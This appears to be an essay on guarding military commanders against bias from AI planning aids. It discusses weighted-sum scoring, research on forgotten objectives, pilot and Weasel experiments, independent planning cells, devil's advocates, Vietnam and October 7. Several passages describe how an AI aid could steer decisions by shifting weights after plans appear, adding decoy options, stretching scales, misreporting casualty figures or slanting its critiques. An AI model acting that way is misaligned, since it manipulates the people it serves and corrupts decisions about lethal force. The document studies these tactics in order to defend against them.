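A commander who finds a promising plan among the rejected ones still has to judge it against the others, and the standard can shift once the plans are visible. An aid that steers towards a fast strike can present speed as the priority today, then present surprise as the priority tomorrow, when the plan it steers towards is slow but quiet. Each argument may sound reasonable on its own. A commander who has already written down what matters, and how much, will at least notice that the aid's argument depends on changing those priorities.

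People also change their criteria when nobody is steering them. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen had participants judge candidates for the job of police chief. Candidates were either streetwise or well educated, and the experimenters varied which strength the man and the woman had. Participants rated education as more important when the man had it. They saw the same strengths in men and women but weighted them differently. When participants committed to the criteria before learning a candidate's sex, the favouritism disappeared.

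The preference for men may depend on who is judging. *Creative destruction in science*, by Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, sets out rival theories for a replication of this work, including one about evaluators' liberal politics and another about participants who guess the study's purpose. A commander's preferences about plans are also very different from a student's preferences about police chiefs. The 2005 result shows how early commitment could work, but it is weak evidence that it would work in a headquarters.

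### Starting from aims instead of options

In his book *Value-Focused Thinking* (1992), the decision analyst Ralph Keeney sets out a method in which people first list what they want to achieve, then use the list both to look for options and to judge them. People usually start with the options in front of them and ask which is best.

The method separates *fundamental objectives*, which matter for their own sake, from *means objectives*, which matter because they help achieve something else. People can tell them apart by asking "why does that matter?" of each objective. A commander may want to destroy a radio mast because the enemy needs it to coordinate an attack, and may want to stop the attack because people would die in it. Saving those people is the fundamental objective and destroying the mast is only a means, so the commander can also consider jamming its signal.

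The earlier comparison of plans A and B used a weighted sum. With three criteria, and weights that add up to 1, the rule is

total = (weight 1 × score 1) + (weight 2 × score 2) + (weight 3 × score 3).

Adding up weighted scores assumes that the value of a gain on one criterion doesn't depend on how the plan does on the others. It also lets a good score on one criterion make up for a bad score on another, so legal limits should be separate conditions that every plan must meet.

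Asking a commander how important civilian safety is "in general" gives a poor weight, because the answer doesn't reflect how much the plans differ in the risk to civilians. If all the plans put about the same number of civilians at risk, civilian safety should hardly affect the choice, however much the commander cares about it. In *swing weighting*, the commander instead judges specific changes. They imagine a plan at the worst level on every criterion and pick the criterion they would most like to move to its best level. That change, or swing, gets 100 points, and the commander rates the swings on the other criteria against it.

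### Three plans, three winners

Suppose a commander has to stop a dangerous target. Before seeing any plan, the staff expects the chance of success to lie between 50 and 90 percent, civilian deaths between 0 and 10, and casualties among the commander's own troops between 0 and 5. The commander scores how much it matters to move from the worst to the best end of each range, giving 100 points to civilian deaths, 60 to success and 40 to own casualties. Dividing each score by the total of 200 gives weights of 50, 30 and 20 percent.

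The aid then presents three plans. The scores in brackets show where each figure falls between the worst level (0) and the best (100).

| Plan | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths | Expected own casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike now | 90% (100) | 8 (20) | 0 (100) |
| Raid tonight | 80% (75) | 2 (80) | 4 (20) |
| Follow the target, strike later | 60% (25) | 0 (100) | 1 (80) |

The commander's weights favour following the target, but other weights favour the other plans.

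| Weights for success, civilians, own troops | Strike | Raid | Follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 50, 20 (set in advance) | 60 | 66.5 | **73.5** |
| 40, 50, 10 | 60 | **72** | 68 |
| 50, 30, 20 | **76** | 65.5 | 58.5 |

None of these weights is absurd. An aid could steer the decision toward the strike just by persuading the commander, after the plans are on the screen, that this target is dangerous enough for success to get half the weight. To get the raid approved, it would need to move only ten points of weight from the troops' safety to success.

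Fixing the weights is not enough if the aid can still change the scales. Suppose it adds a bombardment that would kill 40 civilians, and the software stretches the civilian scale to run from 40 deaths to 0. The strike's eight deaths now score 80 instead of 20. The bombardment works as a decoy even though no one finds it attractive, because the strike now wins under the commander's unchanged weights, with 90 points against 74 for the raid and 73.5 for following the target.

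A headquarters can prevent this by fixing the scales along with the weights. If a plan falls outside a scale, the staff should extend the scale and increase its weight in proportion. If each death counts equally, a swing of 40 deaths should get four times the weight of a swing of 10. Following the target then scores highest again. The commander can also check the trade-off the weights imply, which here equates one civilian death with about 6.7 percentage points of success, and object before any plan depends on it.

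### People forget half of what they want

Writing the criteria first works only if the list is reasonably complete, and people are bad at making complete lists. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked 62 business students to list everything that mattered in choosing a business school, a choice they had all made recently. The students then ticked every objective that mattered to them on a longer list. On average they ticked 13.6 objectives but had thought of 6.0 of those themselves. Seventy-one percent had missed at least one of their top five.

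In a second study, executive students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had listed without help. Thirty-five percent had not listed the objective they ranked first.

More time did not solve the problem. Another 28 students, who were looking for summer internships, had a week to think about their objectives, with a reminder halfway through. They still missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked on a list. On a scale from 1 to 9, they rated the missed objectives at 6.8 and their own at 7.4. People may tick objectives because a list makes them look relevant. To test whether the students were answering carelessly, the researchers added an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it averaged only 2.9.

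Experienced managers did no better. Keeney interviewed 12 executives about what a new software division of Seagate, the disc-drive maker, should achieve. He prompted them with questions about customers, shareholders and society, then sent each a written list to correct. The combined list had 39 objectives, and the executives agreed it represented what the company wanted. On average each had named 14 of them, and only one had named more than half. Bond and colleagues did not test whether incomplete lists led to worse decisions, but an objective left off the list gets a weight of zero.

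Asking people again for their objectives helps a good deal if the request is blunt. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) had 295 business students list their objectives for an internship. The students listed an average of 6.4, then received one of several requests for more.

| Second request | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
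| Warning that people usually list fewer than half | 2.77 |
| Same warning, add at least three | 3.08 |
| Same warning, add at least six | 3.90 |
| Same warning, add at least nine | 4.87 |

The students considered the added objectives about as important as the original ones, so the higher targets did not just produce filler. The missing objectives also tended to be of the same kind. When the researchers sorted the objectives from their earlier studies into four categories, people had covered one fairly well and almost ignored another. A commander focused on the enemy's position might similarly forget a whole category, such as what happens to the town afterwards.

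A staff could therefore list its goals in rounds. The commander, the lawyer, the logistics officer and others each write a list alone. Someone then tells them that they have probably missed half and asks them to double their lists. They compare lists only after this, because hearing other people's ideas early tends to pull everyone towards the same few. Finally, they consult a standard checklist.

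### What army planners already do

US Army doctrine mostly sets goals and weights before options. Its planning procedure, the *military decision-making process*, has seven steps. In the second, mission analysis, the staff works out what the mission requires and proposes criteria for judging courses of action. The chief of staff suggests weights, and the commander approves or changes them at the briefing that ends the step. The staff develops courses of action in the third step, tests them in a war game in the fourth and compares them in the fifth. One reason the doctrine gives for setting the criteria this early is that it removes a source of bias.

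The commander also issues planning guidance after the mission analysis briefing. In it, the commander can set an acceptable level of risk and tell the staff which kinds of plan to develop or avoid. Setting the level of risk helps the staff judge plans, but restricting the kinds of plan can rule out good ones before anyone has thought of them, much as the analyst's request for strikes did in the targeting example.

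In 2016 the U.S. Army amended its *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014) to correct "errors in how to weight evaluation criteria". The Army has since moved the procedure to a separate planning manual, according to its *New and updated field manuals aid commanders, staffs*. Staffs also often fill in the comparison table with ranks, which hide the size of the differences. The three plans above would rank first, second and third on civilian deaths, as if the difference between 0 and 2 deaths were the same as the difference between 2 and 8.

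AI planning tools can take in priorities in several ways, some of which don't leave the commander in charge of the criteria. With COA-GPT, the US Army testbed, the commander and staff describe the mission in text and images before the language model proposes a course of action. They can then correct the proposal, but by that point it may already have shaped what the commander wants.

The system also has its own scoring rule, which Gallitelli (2025) describes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. It simulates a plan, adds 10 points for eliminating enemy forces or seizing key terrain, and subtracts 10 when a friendly unit is lost or retreats. It also counts casualties on both sides. A plan that destroys three enemy units and loses one would score 20, while a plan that takes a bridge without a fight would score 10. The score leaves out civilian harm, the attitude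 of the population and long-term consequences. The criteria are set before anyone sees a plan, as the safeguard requires, but they are set by the system's designers and may be very different from the commander's.

Other designs would go further. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes automating the planning phase from mission analysis to the choice of a plan, with a language model interpreting the operation plan. Because American staffs write their criteria during mission analysis, a system like this in an American headquarters could draft the criteria for judging its own plans.

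### What the aid can still influence

An aid that suggests criteria can steer the commander even if every suggestion is sensible. In another experiment by Bond and colleagues, some students received four sample objectives for choosing a business school, three of them about reputation or ranking. These students did not list reliably more objectives than students who had no samples, and they later recognised more objectives that they had missed (10.8 on average, compared with 7.9). Bond and colleagues suspect that the samples held the students' attention. The aid should therefore offer suggestions only after the staff have written their own lists, if at all.

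Whoever computes the scores has at least as much influence. In the example, if the aid reports five expected civilian deaths from the strike instead of eight, the strike's total rises from 60 to 75, which is higher than the total for following the target. The commander may trust the result more because they set the weights themselves. Someone outside the aid should check at least the figures that determine which option scores highest.

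People who report on a fixed measure may distort it if they have a stake in the result. During the Vietnam War, the Pentagon used the number of enemy dead as a sign of progress, and units exaggerated it to please their superiors. Gallitelli cites a survey in which only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success.

Setting criteria in advance also doesn't let the commander choose a plan that nobody has proposed. If the aid leaves out following the target, the raid scores highest under the commander's weights, with 66.5, and beats the strike. The written aims can still help reveal a missing option if they include minimum standards. Suppose the commander asked in advance for a plan with at most three civilian deaths and at most two casualties among the troops. The strike fails the first standard and the raid fails the second, so the staff has a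 reason to keep looking. Following the target would have met both. Even when every option fails, there may be no better plan, because the standards may be impossible to meet.

### Changing the criteria on the record

The most serious objection to fixing criteria early is that commanders often find out what they want by looking at options. A plan that crosses a dam may be what first makes anyone think about the town's water supply. Keeney himself recommended using the strengths and weaknesses of particular options to find more objectives. Since people miss about half of their objectives at the first attempt, a rule against all changes would lock in an incomplete list. The Center for Army Lessons Learned warns that errors an inexperienced staff makes early in planning become a bigger problem as the work continues.

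A better rule is to allow changes but record them. The staff keeps the original criteria, weights and scales, and notes each change with the time, the reason and the person or system that suggested it. The staff then rescores every plan under both versions. If water supply becomes a criterion, every plan is scored on it, including the one the aid favours. If the same plan scores highest under both versions, the change needs little discussion.

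When a new criterion or weight changes the winner, the commander can ask an officer who hasn't seen the plans, and so has no favourite, whether the change makes sense for the mission. The check takes a few minutes, and a headquarters that has prepared its criteria before a crisis will have fewer changes to check. If most of the revisions recorded over a year moved the choice towards the plan the aid had ranked first, the staff should look at how many of them the aid had suggested.

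## Does it help to think up one's own options first?

Criteria written in advance may show that every plan on the aid's list is poor, but someone still has to think of a better one. Commanders could try to do so before they look at the list. In the earlier example, a single independent plan close to the commander's ideal was enough to limit how far the aid could steer the decision. But people who write their own plans first may think of the same ones as the aid, or give up their own when they see the aid's.

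### Thirty pilots and a bad route

The classic experiment comes from commercial aviation. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, gave 30 airline pilots four imaginary flights. Each aircraft had just taken off and had thunderstorms ahead, and the pilot had to decide what to do. The pilots had 9,300 hours of commercial flying on average. Their screens showed the current weather and a one-hour forecast. Ten pilots used each of three versions of the software:

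1. In the sketching version, pilots drew their own routes on the map, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
2. In the search version, pilots could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
3. The automatic version had both tools and also suggested a route as soon as the flight appeared on the screen.

For the flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers chose weather that would lead the computer to suggest a poor route. The program treated the forecast as certain, so it routed the aircraft east, between two severe storms that might have merged. A western route was safer. Pilots with the search version got the eastern route if they asked for no turbulence or rain, and the western one if they allowed a little of each.

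| Version | Portland flight: took the computer's route, a reasonable one | Oakland flight: took the faster northern side | San Antonio flight: took the poor eastern route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Search | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

In *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues summed up the last column by saying that one design made four times as many pilots accept a poor plan. The counts were four pilots and one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about three times in ten. The statistical evidence is stronger for the differences on the Portland and Oakland flights. The fourth flight, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, had fewer sensible routes, and which version the pilots used made no clear difference.

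The team also ran the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who plan flights from the ground. *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems* (Smith, McCoy and Layton, 1997) covers both groups and concludes that an early suggestion affects how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the alternatives. A poor suggestion could strongly influence them to make a poor decision.

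### What the early suggestion changed

On the Portland flight, all 30 pilots went north of the storm. The ten who sketched had to build the route one leg at a time. At one point they zoomed in on the map to decide whether to turn towards the destination or keep going for another leg. They saw that the shorter leg passed close to the forecast storm, and six of them chose a wider detour in case the forecast was wrong. Of the 20 pilots with the other versions, 18 looked at the computer's route on the national map and decided it seemed fine. All ten sketchers displayed the airways that aircraft can follow, but only five of the pilots with the automatic version did.

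On the San Antonio flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out more than one general direction in detail, compared with five of the sketchers, so blind trust does not explain what happened. Several of the nine plotted a western route, saw moderate turbulence near the end and rejected it for that reason alone. They then went back to the eastern route without considering how uncertain the forecast around it was. One of them said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

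Telling these pilots to "consider alternatives" would not have helped, because they had already done so. They accepted the computer's route by default once they had found a fault in the alternative. When staff use a test to reject a rival plan, a headquarters could require them to apply the same test to the decision aid's plan. On this flight, the pilots would also have had to ask what would happen if the forecast was wrong.

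Pilots who sketched also chose some poor routes. One went all the way around the San Antonio storms and used 24 percent more fuel than the western route needed. On the Oakland flight, four sketchers went south into headwinds, so they used about 3 percent more fuel and took eight minutes longer. Three pilots in that group had never looked at the wind map.

### Going first and then seeing the list

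The sketchers never saw a suggestion, so the pilot experiment did not test what happens when people think first and then read the aid's list. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested this in *Weasel* with 18 members of the US Air Force and Army, who had to list what an enemy might do. The Weasel program lists every arrangement of enemy forces that fits a set of rules and assumptions. In one of the three scenarios, its list was incomplete because it had no plan in which the enemy defended all the approaches.

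Each person used a different procedure for each scenario. In one, they wrote their own list and then chose between it and Weasel's. In another, they wrote their own list and could revise it after seeing Weasel's. In the third, they saw Weasel's list before writing anything.

Writing their own list first did not visibly protect people from ending up with the same gap as Weasel. Five people had that gap (the paper also gives the total as three), and four of them had written their own list first. Two of the three procedures began with people's own lists, so chance alone would put three or four of the five in that group.

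Only one person had made this omission when working by hand. If the counts are right, at least three people had listed a plan that covered every approach and then lost it after seeing Weasel's list. The procedure may have contributed, because people had to choose between two whole lists, and anyone who preferred Weasel's overall had to give up every plan of their own. A headquarters could avoid this by keeping on the commander's screen any plan written before the aid's list arrived, unless a named officer gives a reason for removing it.

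Weasel did help overall. Two evaluators with Army experience scored the lists, and the average score rose when people used the program, mainly among those with less than six years' experience. The average did not fall even in the scenario with the incomplete list.

Going first looks more helpful in studies of tasks that call for a single answer. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI's advice, including asking them for an initial answer. Together these measures reduced over-reliance more than explaining the advice did, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A commander may have to impose such a rule on staff who dislike it.

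An initial answer can also make people slow to accept good advice. Joaquin (2023) studied conservatism bias, the tendency to underreact to new information, in financial decisions. People who received an algorithm's advice before deciding showed less of this bias than those who received it after an initial decision. *The Confidence Equation* (Journal of Management Studies) describes credit-rating studies in which people rarely stopped anchoring on their own first impression, even after three sessions with an AI.

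The first answer may be better used to show where a closer look is needed. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes research on loan decisions in which following the algorithm was usually sensible. People improved on it by correcting a fairly small number of its mistakes, often after noticing that its reasons did not fit the case. Decisions were worse among people who disagreed with it too often. So when a commander's first choice differs from the aid's, the staff could check both plans before either is adopted.

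### How suggestions make ideas more alike

People who see a machine's ideas before forming their own tend to stay close to the machine's. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (2024), Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers rated these writers' stories as more creative on average, but the stories were more alike.

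Similarly, 18 of the 20 pilots with the search or automatic version took the same route on the Portland flight, while the sketchers chose several different routes. Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer should offer the best route of each general kind, such as one north and one south of a storm, so that pilots had to compare them. But they warned that pilots might then fixate on those routes and miss a better one.

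Hiding today's list does not remove the influence of earlier ones. In the credit-rating studies, people's initial estimates moved closer to the AI's suggestions with experience. The estimates also became more accurate, so people were probably learning something useful. But an officer who has read an aid's lists for a year may leave out the same kinds of plan as the aid, even when listing options before seeing the aid's list.

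### Letting the machine criticise

A person can also propose a plan and have the machine check it for faults. Hagglund (1993), in *Introducing expert critiquing systems*, described programs that review a user's plan, point out risks and suggest alternatives.

In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (1995), Guerlain, Smith and colleagues tested a program that critiques its user's work with medical technologists identifying antibodies in blood. Technologists who used the program misdiagnosed significantly fewer of the four cases than those with no computer support. The result is strong, but because the comparison group had no help, it does not show that criticism works better than a recommendation.

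With *evaluative AI*, an approach the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023, the person also comes up with the options. The system helps the user examine the evidence for and against each possibility without recommending one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this approach with ordinary recommendations. The 290 participants judged whether a particular theme was present in sets of 16 words. The AI's help came from GPT-4 output that the researchers had adjusted to be right 70 percent of the time.

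The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, and one of them had no AI at all. People who explored the evidence took longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, while those who just got a recommendation took 28.9. The difference was in how much evidence people needed before they said yes. Benk and Miller measured this threshold as

c = −½ × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false alarm rate)],

where a hit is a theme correctly found, a false alarm is a theme "found" that was not there, and Z converts each rate into a distance on the normal curve. A lower c means that a person says yes on weaker evidence.

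Recommendations lowered the threshold by 0.19, and recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34, from a starting point of 1.16. For a person with a fixed, moderate ability to tell real themes from false ones (a difference of 1 between the two Z values), the larger shift would raise hits from about 25 to 37 percent and false alarms from about 5 to 9 percent. For people who explored the evidence without a recommendation, the threshold was not reliably different from that of people without AI. People who knew more about the task were better at telling real themes from false ones, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold.

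A commander with a lower threshold might approve a strike on weaker evidence that the target is genuine, and an average accuracy score might not show this. However, the puzzles had only yes-or-no answers, so the experiment did not test whether people think of more options when the machine recommends none.

A critic can also steer the decision. A self-interested aid could point out five risks in the commander's own plan and one in the plan it favors, and all six could be real. Requiring it to answer a fixed list of questions about every plan would make this harder. A critic cannot reject a plan before the commander sees it, because the commander wrote it.

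### What going first costs

Alaska Airlines has mixed the two roles. While a dispatcher plans a route, a program called Flyways sends alerts about possible improvements. In a six-month trial that began in 2020, dispatchers accepted 32 percent of its suggestions, according to Aerospace America. Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans* reports that the AI's routes were on average about 5.3 minutes faster than routes devised by people. An interviewee estimated that a person would need 30 or 40 minutes to find such a route. If dispatchers had to find an equally good route before seeing the program's suggestion, each flight would take half an hour or more of extra work.

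The experiment with pilots gives a rough idea of how much quality people lose by working without suggestions. When the computer was wrong, 10 percent of pilots took the dangerous route with sketching, compared with 40 percent with the automatic version. When the computer was right, on the Oakland flight, 40 percent took the slower route with sketching, compared with none with the automatic version. The next table applies these rates to 100 flights, but the groups were small, so the figures are only illustrative.

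| Flights on which the computer is wrong | Dangerous choices that sketching avoids | Slow choices that sketching adds | Sketching pays if a dangerous choice is worse than a slow one by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 100 | 1.5 | 38 | 25 |
| 25 of 100 | 7.5 | 30 | 4 |

Flying between two severe storms could well be more than 25 times as bad as arriving eight minutes late. But a headquarters that uses an accurate aid for routine matters, such as routing supply trucks, would probably lose more than it gained by making staff plan everything themselves first. It could require this only for decisions where a bad plan would kill people.

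### A separate planning cell

A commander could also ask two or three officers to plan without seeing the aid's list. They would work at the same time as the aid, so this would require extra staff more than extra time. They would need to produce only one or two good plans, which the commander would see alongside the aid's.

A cell avoids the problem in the Weasel experiment because its members can't drop a good plan after seeing the machine's list. The commander, who wrote neither set of plans, also has less reason to defend a first idea. But a commander working alone needs no extra staff and knows better than any cell which risks they would accept. There seem to be no direct trials of such cells against an AI aid.

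The cell's plans would be at a disadvantage if they were presented as a page of notes beside the aid's maps and casualty estimates. To avoid this, the cell could use a tool like the pilots' sketching tool, which calculated fuel and arrival times for routes the pilots had drawn but did not propose routes itself. Preferably, the aid would not control this tool.

The cell also needs its own picture of the situation, as one of the sketching pilots showed. He chose the poor eastern route to San Antonio although no computer had suggested it to him. He ruled out the west early because the forecast map showed storms just south of Pueblo, Colorado, though the map of current weather showed none there. The program had produced the same route from the same forecast.

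Suppose the aid misses the best plan in 30 decisions out of 100, and a fully independent cell misses it 40 percent of the time. The cell would find the plan in 18 of those 30. Now suppose that in 20 of the 30, the aid missed the plan because of an error in its picture of the battlefield, such as a bridge wrongly marked as destroyed. A cell that uses the same picture misses the plan in all 20 and finds it in 6 of the other 10, so it finds a third as many as the independent cell. When its plans match the aid's, the commander may take the agreement as confirmation.

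The cell should therefore start from the commander's aims rather than an analyst's request for "ways to strike", and receive at least some reports that the aid has not sorted or summarised. A headquarters can test the cell's independence in an exercise by marking a usable bridge as destroyed on the aid's map. If the cell's plans cross the bridge when the map is correct, but none do when it is marked as destroyed, the cell is relying on the aid's information.

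## Do devil's advocates and red teams work, and why do they become formalities?

A headquarters that can't spare officers for a separate planning cell can still appoint someone to argue against the plan it prefers. From 1587 until it dropped the traditional post in 1983, the Catholic Church had a devil's advocate argue against each candidate for sainthood, for example by disputing the miracles. The psychologist Charlan Nemeth recounts this history in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Armies, companies and intelligence services have borrowed the idea. In experiments an appointed critic is usually better than none, but organisations often get used to the critic and stop listening.

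### Three ways to organise disagreement

A *devil's advocate* argues against the favoured plan, even if he or she agrees with it. If the staff want to strike a target now, the advocate might say that the intelligence is two days old or that the estimate of civilian deaths is too low. The advocate doesn't have to say what the commander should do instead.

*Dialectical inquiry* requires a second plan. One group writes down the assumptions behind the first plan, for example that the target will escape after dark and that no drone is free to follow. Another group assumes the opposite wherever that is plausible and builds the best plan it can on those assumptions. The two groups debate, and the staff base the final plan on the assumptions that hold up. Assuming that a drone is free leads almost directly to a plan to follow the target to open ground, an option the aid had left out.

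The management researcher Cosier thought the fundamental difference between the two methods was whether they require an alternative, and suggested that planners might get the same benefits from a devil's advocate, who doesn't have to propose one. That could be true when the aim is to test one plan's assumptions, but a commander whose list of options is incomplete needs someone to propose the missing alternative.

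A *red team* is a group outside the planning team that attacks a plan or its assumptions. Some red teams play the enemy in a war game, while others look for weak points in the planners' reasoning. A team that plays the enemy can show how a listed plan would fail, but it has no particular reason to think of a different plan for the planners.

### An assigned critic against a real one

Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared the first two methods in *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making* (1986). Groups worked on a business problem by dialectical inquiry, with a devil's advocate, or by simply trying to reach a consensus. The first two methods led to better recommendations and assumptions than consensus did, and dialectical inquiry produced the best assumptions. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and accepted its decision more readily, which helps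 explain why organisations don't keep up the arguing for long.

Later results differ on whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complicated planning task in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*. They found that groups using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than groups using dialectical inquiry, but took longer to write their plans.

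The advantage over consensus looks firmer. *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision‐making* (Schweiger and Sandberg, 1989) compared each group's work with the average of what its members could do alone. Groups that used either method of conflict did significantly better than that average, but consensus groups did not. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), Charles Schwenk summarised the research on devil's advocacy in 1990 and concluded that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than people who were not.

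Schwenk compared having an appointed critic with having none. Nemeth compared an appointed critic with someone who really disagrees. In her first experiment, groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much to pay an injured person for pain and suffering. The participants all favoured a low sum, but the messages they read were scripted. In some groups one member appeared to favour a high sum, and in others the experimenter appeared to have asked that member to argue for one. The member's arguments were the same in both cases.

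Afterwards, the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced the real dissenter considered both sides, while those who had faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons to support their original view.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a better devil's advocate could match a genuine dissenter. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and then each person wrote down as many solutions as possible. There were three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. None of the three significantly changed the number or quality of solutions. Only the dissenter whom nobody had appointed led people to think of more solutions, and more creative ones.

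The third devil's advocate held the same opinion as the real dissenter and made the same points, and the group knew the opinion was sincere. Yet being asked to play the part was enough to remove the benefit. Nemeth suggests that people respond differently to someone playing a role because they can't persuade that person to change position, and she made a similar point in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*. People might react the same way to an AI system assigned to dissent.

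These results conflict with the older ones less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Schweiger and colleagues measured the quality of a group's plan, which an appointed critic can improve by finding faults. Nemeth and colleagues counted new solutions. That count is more relevant to someone worried about what a list leaves out, and the devil's advocate did badly on it. But the experiment used typed messages among strangers, and people who have worked together for a year may be able to tell when a colleague's objection is sincere.

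Research with working adults had similar results. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. Groups tend to look for information that supports the option they already prefer, and real differences of opinion reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did. Combining the two may also help. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment* (Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey, 2009), groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate were less inclined to put more money into a losing choice.

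A commander could therefore ask each officer to write down a preferred plan before anyone speaks. An officer who prefers a different plan from the others should argue for it as a colleague who disagrees, without the title of devil's advocate. If they all agree, an appointed critic is probably still worth having.

### George Ball and the listening president

In 1961 George Ball, a senior State Department official, warned President Kennedy that there would be 300,000 American troops in Vietnam within five years. Kennedy told him he was "crazier than Hell", according to American Diplomacy's *Going to War in Vietnam* (2007). By the end of 1966 there were about 385,000 American troops there.

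Ball argued harder under President Johnson. In October 1964 he wrote a 67-page memorandum that questioned the assumptions behind the policy, and gave it to three of Johnson's most senior advisers. It reached Johnson only in late February 1965, after he had approved a sustained bombing campaign against North Vietnam.

In *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (1968), James Thomson, who had worked on East Asia in the State Department and the White House from 1961 to 1966, described what he called "the domestication of dissenters" in the administration. Once Ball expressed doubts, his colleagues encouraged him to become the in-house devil's advocate on Vietnam and asked him to speak at each new stage of the war. Ball could feel that he had fought for what was right, the others could feel that they had given the case against the war a full hearing, and the escalation continued. Johnson is said to have greeted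 another doubter, Bill Moyers, with "Well, here comes Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Thomson's own superior called him his "favorite dove", and Thomson admits that he enjoyed it.

Ball disliked being called the devil's advocate. In his memoir, *The Past Has Another Pattern* (1982), he wrote that Johnson used the label so that outsiders who heard about Ball's opposition would not think the government was divided. Ball meant what he said, so his position was close to that of the third devil's advocate in Nemeth's experiment, whose sincere argument lost its effect once it became an assignment.

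Hearing out a dissenter can serve people who have already made up their minds. In July 1965, Johnson had to decide whether to send many more troops to Vietnam. Ball had by then written an actual alternative, which was to cut American losses and negotiate a way out. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent Johnson the rival proposals on 1 July with a note saying he expected Johnson would want to "listen hard to George Ball and then reject his proposal". The discussion could then move to the narrower choice between two ways of staying in the war. Johnson approved a large increase at the end of the month.

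Johnson's options included leaving Vietnam, and Ball argued for it capably. Johnson may have rejected it on the merits, or because he feared the political cost of losing a war. But hearing Ball's case also let him say that he had considered leaving.

Thomson also explains why dissenters hold back. Officials want to keep what people in Washington called their "effectiveness", so they give way on one issue to have influence on the next, and many then give way again. A critic whose job depends on being invited to the next meeting has even more reason to learn which objections the others will tolerate. Thomson was a participant with doubts of his own, and his essay is testimony from one side. He allows that things might have got worse faster if Ball had said nothing.

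### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Egypt and Syria surprised Israel with an attack in October 1973. The Agranat Commission investigated the failure, and on its recommendation Israeli military intelligence set up a control unit to examine raw intelligence from a different perspective than its main Research Division, according to the Kohelet Policy Forum. People called the unit Ipcha Mistabra, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is likely". According to Al Majalla's *How Israel misread Hamas*, it had the same data as the researchers it was supposed to contradict, and several of its members became well-known figures in Israeli security.

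The unit later shrank. All Israel News reports that it had two officers when Hamas attacked from Gaza on 7 October 2023, and that they could challenge only the Research Division's assessments.

In 2023, Israeli intelligence leaders believed that Hamas did not want a war. The head of the IDF's devil's advocate unit challenged this belief four times in one week in September, according to a letter the officer wrote that December. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* reports that the officer sent out written assessments on 21 and 26 September, spoke at a yearly intelligence meeting on the 26th, and repeated the argument the next day in front of the head of military intelligence. The letter describes the two assessments as "widely distributed" among military and political decision-makers. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *One Year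 Later, Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures*, says that senior officials ignored both assessments.

The warnings came early enough to be useful and went to the right people, so something else must explain their small effect. Al Majalla suggests that a unit whose job is to contradict a good intelligence service is bound to be wrong most of the time, and that people had stopped listening. If the main assessment is right 95 times out of 100, a unit that contradicts it every time will be wrong 95 times. Readers also learn nothing from the fact that the unit objects, because it always does.

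A critic can be more useful if it doesn't always have to disagree. Suppose the unit may now stay silent, and that it objects to 3 of the 5 mistaken assessments and 10 of the 95 sound ones. It is still wrong in 10 of its 13 objections, but when it objects, the chance that the main assessment is mistaken rises from 5 percent to 23 percent, and a 23 percent chance of war is a good reason to reinforce a border.

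Events around the time of the second paper may have made things worse. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024), a scholarly analysis of the surprise, describes how officers in the south feared a limited attack around the Day of Atonement, on 24 and 25 September, and sent extra battalions to the border. When no attack came, they became more confident that Hamas was afraid of them. The devil's advocate wrote the second paper the next day.

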